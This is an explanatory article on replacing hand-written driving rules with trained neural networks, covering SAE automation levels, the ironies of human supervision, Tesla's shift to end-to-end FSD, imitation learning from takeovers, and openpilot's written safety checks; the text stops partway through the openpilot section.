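# Replacing hand-written rules with trained networks in safety-critical systems, and the human who takes over

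## Rules, trained networks and human supervision: the basic ideas

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include the software that brakes a car and the cockpit unit that warns airline pilots to climb when another aircraft comes too close. For most of their history, engineers wrote the decision logic of such systems by hand, condition by condition. More and more of it now comes from training a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers gather examples of good behaviour, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs come close to the examples.

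Most public experience with replacing hand-written rules with trained networks comes from cars. Companies have usually put the new software on the road in stages, with a person in the driver's seat told to watch and take control when the software errs. This approach is cautious in many ways, but it relies on people paying steady attention to a machine that nearly always works, which people do badly. It also makes the software's safety record harder to interpret, because crashes depend on both the software and the person.

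### Stopping for a car, by rules

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, and another car is standing still in its lane. A modular stack is driving software split into separate parts, each passing its output to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the parts as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Sensing delivers camera images and radar or laser returns. Perception turns these into a short description: car, own lane, 150 metres ahead, speed zero. Prediction estimates where that car will be over the next few seconds, in this case the same place. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the chosen speed into brake pressure.

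As a rule, the planning step can be very short. To stop a distance *s* behind an obstacle that is a distance *d* away, a car moving at speed *v* needs a steady deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d-s)}$$

An engineer might set *s* at 5 metres and write a rule to start braking once *a* reaches 2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, braking starts 105 metres from the stationary car. These values are invented, but they illustrate "hand-written rules", which are program logic in which an engineer has stated what the system does in each condition.

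Hand-written rules appeal to safety engineers because a requirement such as "stop at least five metres behind a stationary vehicle" corresponds to a particular line of code that a reviewer can read. If passengers complain that the car stops too close, an engineer can change the 5 to a 7 and calculate, without a road test, that braking will now begin at 107 metres. The change doesn't affect how the car behaves at roundabouts. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) notes that when the car misbehaves, engineers can trace the fault to its origin, such as an object that perception missed.

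Real stacks are much bigger than this. Tampuu and colleagues describe Stanley, the vehicle that won the 2005 Grand Challenge (a race for driverless vehicles run by the American defence research agency DARPA), as having around thirty modules in six layers. Somebody has to design every connection between modules, and errors can pass from one module to the next. If perception wrongly places the stationary car in the neighbouring lane, the driverless car will not brake, even though the braking rule works as written.

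A subtler weakness is that the modules pass limited information to one another. The perception module commonly reduces each moving object to a labelled three-dimensional box, and the planner cannot recover anything the box leaves out. A human driver might notice that a stationary car has its hazard lights on and a door half open, but the planner has no access to either detail unless an engineer thought to include it.

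Tampuu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ball that rolls into the road. In a residential street a child may follow it, so the car should slow down. On a motorway, hard braking may cause a rear-end collision, and hitting the ball may be less dangerous. To handle both cases, the perception engineers must first decide that "ball" is a category worth detecting, and the engineers who build the later stages must then specify how strongly the car should avoid it on each kind of road. Roadworks, earlier crashes and other drivers' mistakes need the same treatment. Engineers call such situations the long tail. Each is rare, but together they are common, and nobody can write rules for all of them.

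### The same stop, learned from examples

An end-to-end network replaces the chain. Engineers train it as a whole to turn sensor input into a driving path or into control commands. The dominant method in the literature that Tampuu and colleagues surveyed is imitation learning. A fleet records what its sensors registered at each moment, *x*, and what the human driver did, *a*. Training then searches for the network parameters *θ* that make the network's output *f* match the human's action as closely as possible, on average, over all *N* recorded moments:

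$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-a_i\right\rVert^2$$

Trained networks have been used for driving since at least 1989, when a network called ALVINN steered a test vehicle along public roads, though it could do little more than follow a road. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse laser range image, and it had only 29 units between input and output.

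If the recordings contain many thousands of approaches to stationary cars, a modern network will learn to stop behind them. It will probably brake more smoothly than the rule above, which switches from no braking to firm braking at a threshold, because human drivers press the pedal gradually and the network copies them. It can also use cues that no engineer listed. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night that can be detected from the reflection of its headlights. A network trained on raw images can learn to respond to that reflection, but a stack that passes only boxes from one stage to the next has no way to pass it on.

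The gain on rare situations is easy to overstate. A learned component (any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data) needs no rule for the rolling ball, but its training must include something similar. Most of the recordings show ordinary driving, and a procedure that minimises average error can do worse on rare, hard cases in order to imitate common, easy ones more exactly. Tampuu and colleagues cite work in which more training data made a network generalise worse. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) also points out that a system that learns by imitation can perform no better than the expert it imitates.

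Another problem is distribution shift, where the network meets situations that were rare in its training data. The human drivers in the recordings braked in good time, so the data contain few examples of being 30 metres from a stationary car at full speed. If the network brakes slightly late, it ends up in that situation with little to imitate. One remedy is to let the network drive, have a human override it when it errs, and train it on the corrections. The person who takes over may therefore supply training data as well as prevent a crash.

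A trained network gives the engineers none of the conveniences of the braking rule. The rule's 5 and 2 appear nowhere in the network. The stopping distance depends jointly on a vast number of parameters, which also govern how the car handles roundabouts. To fix the complaint about stopping too close, the team adds examples or changes the training objective, retrains the network, and then has to test everything, since the new network may behave differently from the old one in any situation. Requirements still exist on paper, but a reviewer can check them only by experiment. Kapse's 2026 review lists much the same strengths and weaknesses as Tampuu and colleagues did in 2020. Both works are surveys, so their agreement is evidence that the trade-off is standard teaching in the field, but it doesn't show how large the trade-off is.

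A modular stack can contain trained networks. Its perception part is usually one, and engineers can replace the planner with another while leaving the chain in place. Many designs with a learned driver also include a safety layer, which is hand-written code that checks or limits the output of a learned component. In the running example, such a layer could compute *a* independently and apply the brakes whenever the value passes 5 and the network has not acted. The safety layer can fail if its own information about the stationary car's position is wrong.

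### Who is driving

How much this matters for safety depends on what the person in the car is supposed to do. SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016, provides the common vocabulary. It sorts driving features into six levels according to who performs which part of the driving.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the system cannot continue |
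|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and system, one each | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System |

Levels 1 to 4 work only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the feature. Level 5 has no such limit. In everyday usage, "driver assistance" also covers Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed while a human must supervise at all times. "Automated driving" covers Levels 3 to 5, where the system does the whole driving task while engaged. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the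 standard, describes the boundary between the two as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for supervision. A Level 2 driver has to keep watching and notice the system's mistakes unaided. At Level 3 the system must detect that it is reaching its limits and signal in time, and the human only has to be receptive to that signal or to something obvious like a burst tyre. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can hear without watching it.

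A level describes the manufacturer's design intent and the division of roles that follows from it, although people regularly read the levels as a quality scale. A driver who ignores the road in a Level 2 car is still its driver. A Level 4 prototype stays Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it throughout and brakes when necessary. Two cars with equally capable software and equally watchful humans could therefore have different levels. SAE International accepts that nobody can determine a feature's level by observing it on the road.

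### Interventions, takeovers and disengagements

Published statistics use four terms interchangeably for what happens between the person and the system. An intervention is any human input that corrects the system, whether or not it switches the system off. A takeover occurs when the human resumes control, either on request or on their own initiative. A takeover request is the system's signal that the human must resume control; SAE International calls this a "request to intervene". A disengagement is the logged moment when the system switches from engaged to off.

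An intervention, a takeover and a disengagement often happen together, but not always. When the car fails to slow for a stationary vehicle and the driver brakes hard, that one movement is all three in most cars. A driver who presses the accelerator because the car is slow to move off at a green light has intervened, but the system may stay engaged. A driver who switches the system off at the end of the motorway has taken over and produced a disengagement, although there was no error. A sleeping driver at Level 3 can get a takeover request and never take over, in which case some vehicles will stop in their lane.

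The system can also switch itself off because of the human. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, found that respondents had experienced disengagements when the hands-on-wheel sensor detected too little engagement. This sensor is a simple form of driver monitoring, which uses sensors and warnings to check whether the driver is attentive. The findings are based on users' recollections rather than vehicle logs, and the study does not establish whether disengagements raise or lower the risk of a crash. Still, they give reason to doubt that the raw number of disengagements is a good measure of software errors.

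Who the human is also matters. A safety driver is a trained employee who supervises a test vehicle. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes the job as monitoring the vehicle at all times and taking control if the technology fails. The employer can limit shift lengths, put a second person in the car, review video and dismiss drivers who look at their phones. An ordinary owner has bought a feature marketed as making driving less tiring, may have read only part of the manual, and is not accountable to anyone until something goes wrong.

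Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set three conditions for a credible claim that supervised testing is safe. The supervisor must be alert enough to respond in time, the supervisor must manage the failure adequately, and the failures must be of a kind that a human can supervise. They wrote about test programmes but suggested that a similar analysis could apply to cars on sale. Manufacturers have far less control over the first two conditions when the supervisor is a customer.

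### The arithmetic of the supervised pair

Koopman and Osyk treat the vehicle and its supervisor as one combined system, and the central difficulty follows from a single multiplication:

**crash rate of the supervised pair = rate of dangerous system errors × share the human fails to catch**

A dangerous error here means one that ends in a crash if nobody acts. All the numbers in the following table are invented.

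| Software | Dangerous errors | Share the human catches | Crashes of the pair | Crashes without the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1 per 10,000 miles | 99.9% | 1 per 10 million miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Later version, attentive driver | 1 per 100,000 miles | 99% | 1 per 10 million miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Later version, inattentive driver | 1 per 100,000 miles | 95% | 1 per 2 million miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |

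The later software makes a tenth as many errors. If the driver now misses one error in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the software and driver together are no safer than before. If the driver misses one in twenty, they are five times as dangerous as before, even though the driver still catches 95% of the errors.

Now suppose the company removes the driver because of the record of one crash per 10 million miles. The later version then crashes once every 100,000 miles, a hundred times the recorded rate. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) uses an estimate of roughly 160,000 miles per crash for human drivers. The hypothetical software would therefore have seemed about sixty times safer than human drivers when it actually crashed more often than they do.

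The same article applies the point to Google's self-driving cars. By April 2013 they had covered over 435,000 miles on public roads with one crash, which Google attributed to the human at the wheel. According to the article, those miles did not represent unassisted driving, because test drivers had to step in to prevent hazardous situations. The number of crashes that would have happened without the human is hard to estimate. One approach is counterfactual simulation, which models what would have happened had the human not taken over.

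The formula leaves out crashes that the human causes, for instance by grabbing the wheel when the car was behaving correctly, and crashes that neither the human nor the car could have prevented. More seriously, it doesn't show that the catch rate generally changes when engineers reduce the error rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* observes that a human's chance of success depends on the mix of failures that the learned functions produce, and that this mix changes as the software evolves.

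The effect can be severe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 98 of every 100 errors are slow drifts, which the driver always corrects, and 2 are sudden swerves, of which the driver catches one. The driver catches 99% of the errors, and the one missed causes a crash. Retraining then removes all the drifts. The software now makes a fiftieth as many errors, but the driver catches only 50% of them, and there is still one crash. This example assumes that the driver stays as alert as before. Real drivers probably become less alert, which is the older and better-known half of the problem.

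### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, first stated it clearly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator must then do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, monitor the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

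Taking over needs skill, and skills fade without practice, particularly fine judgements of when to adjust the controls and by how much. An experienced operator who has spent months only watching may have lost those skills. Yet a takeover usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs to be better than average. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. That takes time to learn, so someone who has to act at once has very little information. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

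Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, which had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also stop checking equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a written log does little, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person, the operator has no good basis for deciding when to overrule it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

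As the first factor in the formula falls, the second tends to rise. Koopman and Osyk make the same claim about test vehicles, arguing that supervision becomes harder as the automation matures. Their argument gives the direction of this relationship, but measurements of drivers are needed to determine how steep it is.

Bainbridge's argument applies to cars with some changes. Most owners still drive by hand some of the time, so their skills should fade more slowly than a plant operator's. Her remark about overruling a superior machine also fits current cars poorly, because an attentive person can often see that the car is about to make a mistake. But a trained network puts the supervisor in a position that is in one respect worse than anything she described. She asked that a computer whose decisions people must check should reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, and an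 end-to-end network meets neither condition.

The other big difference is the time available to respond. Bainbridge thought a manual response could work if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator found out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. A driver travelling at 20 metres per second who looks up 60 metres from a stationary car has three seconds before reaching it.

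## Tesla: how trained networks displaced hand-written driving code

Tesla, the American electric-car maker, replaced much of its hand-written driving logic with trained networks in cars its customers were already using. It has sold driver assistance as Autopilot, which began with lane keeping and distance keeping on motorways, and as Full Self-Driving (FSD), which extended it to city streets. Despite its name, FSD in a customer's car is a Level 2 system, and Tesla now labels it "Supervised". The replacement took about eight years, starting with the interpretation of camera images and moving towards control of steering, acceleration and braking.

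### From the cameras to the planner

Tesla's first Autopilot, which reached customers in 2015, recognised lanes and vehicles with a chip and software from the supplier Mobileye. The two companies parted in 2016, and Tesla began training its own perception networks. Andrej Karpathy, who led that work from 2017, called the approach "software 2.0", in which engineers assemble examples and training produces the program. At a 2018 conference, Electrek reported, he said he had pushed for more of it in Autopilot and now lost sleep over datasets instead of algorithms. Even lane markings were hard to label because they vary so much between regions.

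*Tesla AI Day 2021*, a recorded presentation by Tesla's engineers, is the most detailed public account of the next stage. Karpathy described a network with a shared trunk, which extracts features from an image, and separate "heads" that branch off it to find cars, traffic lights or lanes. The team could retrain one head without affecting the others, so it didn't have to retest every other function.

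This network processed one image at a time, which became a problem with Smart Summon, a feature that brings a parked car to its owner. To cross a car park, the software needs the positions of the kerbs around the car, but the network only marked kerbs in separate camera images. Tesla's engineers wrote a C++ program, the occupancy tracker, to project those marks onto the ground and stitch them together across cameras and over time. Karpathy said tuning it by hand was extremely complicated. Its results were also poor, since a small error in a pixel's estimated distance can place a kerb far from its true position.

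Tesla replaced the tracker with a network that took in all eight camera images together and output positions in three dimensions. Tesla later gave the network a memory of recent video, so that its output still included a car briefly hidden behind another. Networks had now replaced the hand-written code that connected perception to planning, but the planner itself was still hand-written.

Ashok Elluswamy, who then led planning and now heads Tesla's AI work, explained that planner at the same event. It simulated thousands of manoeuvres with simple physics and chose one based on safety, comfort and the chance of making the next turn. Numerical optimisation then smoothed the path. The method worked on orderly roads, but Elluswamy doubted that it could run fast enough where cars and pedestrians constantly cross each other's paths.

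He illustrated the difficulty with a toy parking problem. A standard search algorithm, guided only by the straight-line distance to the parking space, examined 400,000 positions before it found a way in. Adding a navigation route cut that to 22,000. With a trained network estimating which moves were promising, the search needed only 288 positions, and hand-written cost functions could still define a good path. Tesla planned at the time to run a hand-written planner and a network planner side by side, with hand-written code in the final stage issuing the steering and acceleration commands.

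By the following year's AI Day, networks were also helping to judge the paths. CleanTechnica's *Similarities Between Tesla FSD And Cruise, Argo AI, & Waymo* (2022) relays an outside software engineer's summary of the presentation. The software generated many candidate paths and scored them with checks for collisions and comfort. It also used a network, trained on past interventions, that estimated whether a human would take over if the car followed a given path. Personal notes by chshih2 (2023), in *Tesla autopilot planning*, list the same kinds of score and add that the candidates themselves could come from optimisation or from a network. Tesla has not published the formula, but a simple version for a path *τ* would be

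$$J(\tau)=w_1\,C_{\text{collision}}(\tau)+w_2\,C_{\text{discomfort}}(\tau)+w_3\,P(\text{takeover}\mid\tau)$$

where the planner picks the path with the lowest *J*. An engineer can still read the first two terms and adjust the weights *w*. The third has no such definition, and its value depends on what annoyed or frightened earlier drivers.

Another project went further and used a trained network to plan the car's path. *Cars that learn from humans*, an online copy of a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, quotes the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff on this "neural network planner", which relied partly on millions of examples of human driving. Shroff presented it as a new layer alongside the rules, but within about a year Tesla had made it the basis of the whole system.

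### Version 12 and its successors

Musk demonstrated FSD version 12 in a live video in August 2023, driving around Palo Alto with Elluswamy beside him. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ and that there was "basically none of that in version 12". Some web pages credit the figure to Karpathy at the 2022 AI Day, but that event took place at the end of September, and he had left his job as Tesla's AI director in July (Fortune, 2022).

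Customers began to receive version 12 in early 2024. In the release notes, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, Tesla wrote that version 12 "upgrades the city-streets driving stack to a single end-to-end neural network", which was trained on millions of video clips and replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". This claim is narrower than Musk's because it covers only city streets. Motorway driving used the older hand-written code until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, a car could switch from the trained network to hand-written rules when it left a city street and joined a motorway.

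Version 13 followed in late 2024 and, according to Tesla, used the full resolution and frame rate of the cameras in newer cars. In October 2025, version 14 moved more of the task into the network. Its release notes, published by Electrek (2025), list navigation and routing among the network's functions, whereas earlier versions had given the network a route to follow. Version 14.3, in April 2026, included what Tesla called an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage (Tesla North, *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and training strengthens those that score well, so the network can in principle do better than the humans it first copied. Tesla's notes do not give the scoring rule.

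The first customers received version 15 on 21 November 2026, and Musk has announced a wide release for December. Tesla's notes, in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe a model that learns how to choose routes from the fleet's habits, at first only for the start and end of a trip. Musk has said the new network has about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, but techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* points out that Tesla had published no count at the launch.

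### Choosing whom to imitate

Version 12 was built around imitation learning, so how well it drives depends on whose driving Tesla selects for training. Teslarati, drawing on Isaacson's book, reported that Musk told the staff who reviewed footage to favour what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Accounts of how much footage there was differ. Teslarati reported 10 million video clips by early 2023, whereas Greenspun (2023) quotes Isaacson as writing 10 million frames. At 36 frames per second, 10 million frames from one camera would last about 77 hours. Ten million clips would last 125,000 hours at 45 seconds each, the shorter of the lengths Elluswamy mentioned in 2021.

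Tesla's problem since then has been too much data. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), a conference talk, Elluswamy said that the fleet offers more driving than Tesla could store, most of it dull. To collect the useful part, Tesla equips some cars with triggers for particular events or small networks that look for particular scenes. It also compares its model's predictions with what then happened, and a large gap suggests a clip worth keeping.

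Selecting varied clips also helps keep the network from learning false patterns. Elluswamy estimates that thirty seconds of input from all the cameras amounts to about two billion tokens (small units of data), from which the network must produce two, the next steering and acceleration values. With so much input, many accidental patterns will fit the training examples. In a 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he gave the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Varied clips make such a pattern less reliable, so the network is less likely to learn it.

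### The stop sign

A network can imitate human drivers well and still drive incorrectly, as stop signs show. A written rule can simply tell the car to stop at the line and move off once the junction is clear. But during the 2023 demonstration, Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of human drivers actually stop at stop signs. He didn't define a stop and Tesla published no data, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but casual observation of quiet American junctions supports the broader claim that few drivers stop completely.

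Suppose, for illustration, that 995 of every 1,000 drivers roll through at 8 kilometres per hour and the other 5 stop. A network that minimises squared error, and cannot tell the two groups apart, learns the average of their speeds:

$$0.995\times 8+0.005\times 0=7.96\ \text{km/h}$$

Adding clips of full stops lowers the predicted speed but doesn't reliably produce a full stop. If half the clips show a full stop, a network that predicts a single speed learns the average, 4 kilometres per hour, which is still illegal and which no driver in the data chose. A network that predicts several possible actions, each with a probability, avoids this averaging, but if trained on the original data it would give a rolling stop a probability of 99.5%. To get a reliable full stop from imitation, Tesla has to remove the rolling examples or give them almost no weight.

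Clips of full stops are therefore scarce. At a rate of 0.5%, the team would need two million approaches to collect 10,000 of them. The drivers who stopped may also have had a reason other than the sign, such as a pedestrian or a police car. A network trained on those clips could learn to stop for pedestrians and roll through when the junction is empty. The team therefore needs full stops at empty junctions, which are even rarer.

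Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. The training had not fully worked by the time of the demonstration, when, according to Kothari, the car slowed at one sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. A similar fault in hand-written code had been easier to fix. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose software deliberately rolled through some all-way stops, and it switched the feature off.

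### Why copying drifts, and what corrections add

Even perfectly chosen clips don't prevent distribution shift. One small error puts the car in a situation that rarely appears in recordings of good drivers, and the network is more likely to err again there.

The effect grows quickly with the length of a trip. Let *ε* be the chance of a wrong action at each step in familiar situations, and let the trip last *T* steps. In the worst case the network never recovers from its first error, so that an error at step *t* spoils all the steps that remain. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

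$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

A network that makes ten decisions per second makes 1,000 on a 100-second trip. With an error rate of 1 in 100,000, it would make 0.01 bad decisions per trip on average if it recovered at once from every error, but could make about 5 if it never recovered. Doubling the length of the trip doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

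The standard remedy, training on corrections, comes from Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds. Engineers first train a network on human driving. They then let the network drive and record the situations it gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes. A human expert supplies the right action for each situation, and the engineers add these examples to the old ones and retrain the network. After enough rounds, the training data cover the situations the network actually encounters. If the expert can recover from a mistake with little further error, and the network can fit the combined data well, errors grow roughly in proportion to *T* instead of its square.

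A customer who takes over from FSD supplies similar but less complete information. The expert in DAgger labels every situation the network reaches, while the customer supplies an action only after deciding to intervene, a second or more after the mistake began. If the driver does nothing, the car may have been driving well, or the driver may have been looking at a phone.

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, describe an earlier method that deals with the delay. It treats driving without interventions as acceptable. It treats the stretch from shortly before the human takes over until shortly before they hand back control as bad, and training discourages what the system did during that stretch. They warn that such methods work well only when an expert intervenes consistently, which ordinary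 drivers do not. If an inattentive owner failed to correct a drift towards the kerb, the method would count the drift as acceptable.

Tesla has described only in outline how it uses interventions. The planner it presented in 2022 used them to predict takeovers. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy showed a clip in which FSD passed too close to someone walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the scene with newer software to check that the car now left more room. Since version 14.3.2, according to TeslaMagz's *V14.3.2 (2026.2.9.8)*, drivers have been able to select a reason after an intervention. That could help Tesla distinguish interventions made because the car approached a cyclist dangerously from those made because the driver wanted to use another lane, although a tired driver may select a reason carelessly.

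### A published test of learning from takeovers

Schwager and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, published a test of learning from takeovers on a much simpler system, a Level 1 function that controls only speed, using map data to slow for bends and speed limits. It learns using a short written formula instead of a neural network, so every step is visible.

Suppose a driver presses the accelerator from the 200-metre mark to the 240-metre mark. People react late, so the algorithm assumes the driver already wanted to go faster before that. It stretches the recording backwards by half its length, so that it begins at 180 metres, and adjusts the speeds to avoid a sudden jump. People also overreact, so the algorithm averages the driver's speed with the system's own. If the system had planned 60 kilometres per hour at some point and the adjusted recording shows 70, the new target is 65. After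 some smoothing, the car uses the resulting speed profile on the next drive along the same road.

Forty-three people drove 4.5 kilometres of winding country road in a moving-base simulator, first with the standard version and then with the adaptive one. The share of driving time with an intervention active fell from 55% to 23%, and average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5.

The experiment shows that takeovers contain usable information about what drivers want, but the size of the effect is less certain. The participants were recruited internally, and all of them drove the adaptive version second, after more practice. The method of counting interventions also favoured the adaptive version. When a driver changed the set speed in the standard version, all the time the change was active counted as intervention. Once the adaptive version had stored the change, that time no longer counted.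 The separate measure for the pedals, which avoids this problem, fell by less, from 22% to 12%.

The stop-sign problem also reappeared. The standard version never exceeded the speed limit, but the adaptive version could, because it had learned from drivers who pressed the accelerator. It also learned from accidental inputs, which participants found irritating to undo. The researchers concluded that a real product must first classify each intervention and learn only from consistent ones. These steps would not filter out an illegal habit that a driver repeats consistently.

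### Tesla's case for a single network

Elluswamy's main argument is that engineers can't write down what people want from a driver. He gives the example of a large puddle that covers the car's lane on a two-way road. A hand-written planner normally gives a heavy penalty to entering the oncoming lane. To get around the puddle, it would need one penalty for driving through deep water and another for using an empty oncoming lane with a clear view, and both would have to lead to sensible driving in every other situation. Human drivers make such judgements constantly, so a network can learn them from examples.

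He also cites the information lost between perception and planning, particularly about uncertainty. A single network also performs the same amount of computation on every cycle, so it responds after a predictable delay, whereas hand-written code may take longer when a scene is crowded.

Elluswamy's best evidence is a motorway clip in which the car ahead spins, hits the barrier and rebounds into the Tesla's lane. FSD began braking at about 4 metres per second squared before the impact, while the spinning car was still moving out of the way. A rule that brakes for obstacles in the lane would not have braked until the car rebounded. Elluswamy also said that the software handled Chinese roads on its first release there with no Chinese training data. Tesla chose both examples from its successes. They show that the network can do these things, but judging how reliably it does them would require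 seeing its failures in similar scenes.

### Regressions, explanations and tests

The obvious engineering drawback of a single network is regression, where an update improves one behaviour and damages another. Karpathy's separate heads had given some protection that a single network lacks, because retraining the traffic-light head left the lane head unchanged.

Elluswamy takes the opposite view. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* he described a "whack-a-mole problem" in which fixing one thing breaks another, and he argued that a single network solves it, because a large enough network trained on all the difficult cases together has to do well on all of them at once. This is a fair reply where hand-written rules interfere with one another, but it holds only for the cases in the training set, and Elluswamy said that good evaluation must catch whatever still breaks before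 release. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 gets release date from Elon Musk* (2026), a largely enthusiastic preview of version 15, still complained of "routine bugs from update to update". That is one reviewer's impression, and not every new bug is a regression, but it suggests that the problem had not gone away.

A trained network's decisions are also harder to explain. When the old planner chose a bad path, an engineer could look up the path's scores. Tesla instead has the driving network produce additional outputs, such as the positions of objects, the edges of the road, or an explanation in words of the car's action. If the car drives towards a closed road, engineers can check whether the network detected the cones. These outputs help engineers find faults, but they are weaker as proof of safety because the car follows only the steering and acceleration outputs. The network could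 output a pedestrian's correct position and still steer too close, and its explanation might not match the computation that moved the wheel.

Earlier versions of Tesla's FSD drew the objects they had detected on the driver's screen. Version 15 instead shows a realistic generated video of the surroundings. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces the video. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026) reports that a separate model generates it and shares only an early processing stage with the driving model. If that is right, a cyclist could appear clearly on the screen while the driving model gives that cyclist too little weight, so a supervisor would be wrong to take the picture as evidence that the car is about to yield.

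Elluswamy regards evaluation as the hardest part. The easy method is to run the network on recorded footage and compare its actions with the human's, but he acknowledged that a network can do extremely well on this test and still drive badly. One reason is that the test doesn't capture drift, because the human's actions determine the next frame in a recording and the network's errors never affect what it sees.

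Tesla therefore trained a second network as a simulator. Given past video and an action, it generates what all eight cameras would show next. The driving network responds, the simulator generates the next moment, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can use this to replay an old failure or to make a car suddenly cut in during an ordinary motorway scene. This improves on checking recorded footage, but both networks learned from the same fleet's data. Where the fleet has recorded few examples, such as cars sliding on ice, both may be wrong together. Elluswamy's 2025 talk included impressive generated video but no measure of how often simulated outcomes match real ones.

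The headline result for version 15 is also hard to check. Tesla wrote in the release notes that a new vision component improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". At launch, it had not said what counts as a critical intervention or which earlier figure it used for comparison. Interventions could have fallen because the software improved or because drivers stopped watching closely.

### How much written code remains

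A safety layer would ease some of these worries, because a reviewer could at least read the code that limits the network. It is not publicly known whether FSD has a layer that can overrule the network's steering or braking, or how much other hand-written code remains. When Musk said in 2023 that "there's no line of code", he was demonstrating a prototype and talking about driving behaviour. Tesla's release notes describe what the network replaced on city streets but not what remained. The design that Tesla presented in 2021 still had a hand-written stage between the network and the controls, but by 2025 Elluswamy was describing a network that produces the control actions itself.

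Some features look like ordinary programming. Version 15 can slow down for speed cameras, and if the driver cancels this twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and doesn't slow there again. Engineers typically write rules for tasks like counting cancellations and storing locations, although Tesla has not said how it built the feature.

According to Elluswamy, each car has two processors that each run a copy of the networks and compare results. If one processor fails, the other can keep driving the car. This protects against broken hardware, but two copies of the same network will usually make the same mistake about a stop sign.

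## Trained driving models kept inside written limits: openpilot, Mobileye and Waymo

Unlike Tesla, three developers have publicly described checks that can overrule their driving networks. Comma.ai, an American start-up, publishes the code for its checks. Mobileye, which supplied Tesla's first Autopilot, has published the mathematics behind its checks. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has published descriptions of how it checks its network.

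### From openpilot's network to the steering

Comma.ai sells a small camera unit that owners fit to an ordinary car. The unit runs openpilot, a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed. It works with more than 325 car models, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). An end-to-end network takes in camera images and outputs the path the car should follow, and conventional control code converts that path into requests for steering and acceleration.

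The requests travel as short messages over the CAN bus, the shared wiring that connects a car's computers. On the way they pass through the panda, a board with its own microcontroller. According to *Welcome to panda*, the project's introduction to the board, the board's firmware includes safety code from opendbc, comma.ai's public library of car interfaces. This C code is openpilot's safety layer. When the panda starts up, it sends nothing to the car until the main software selects a safety mode.

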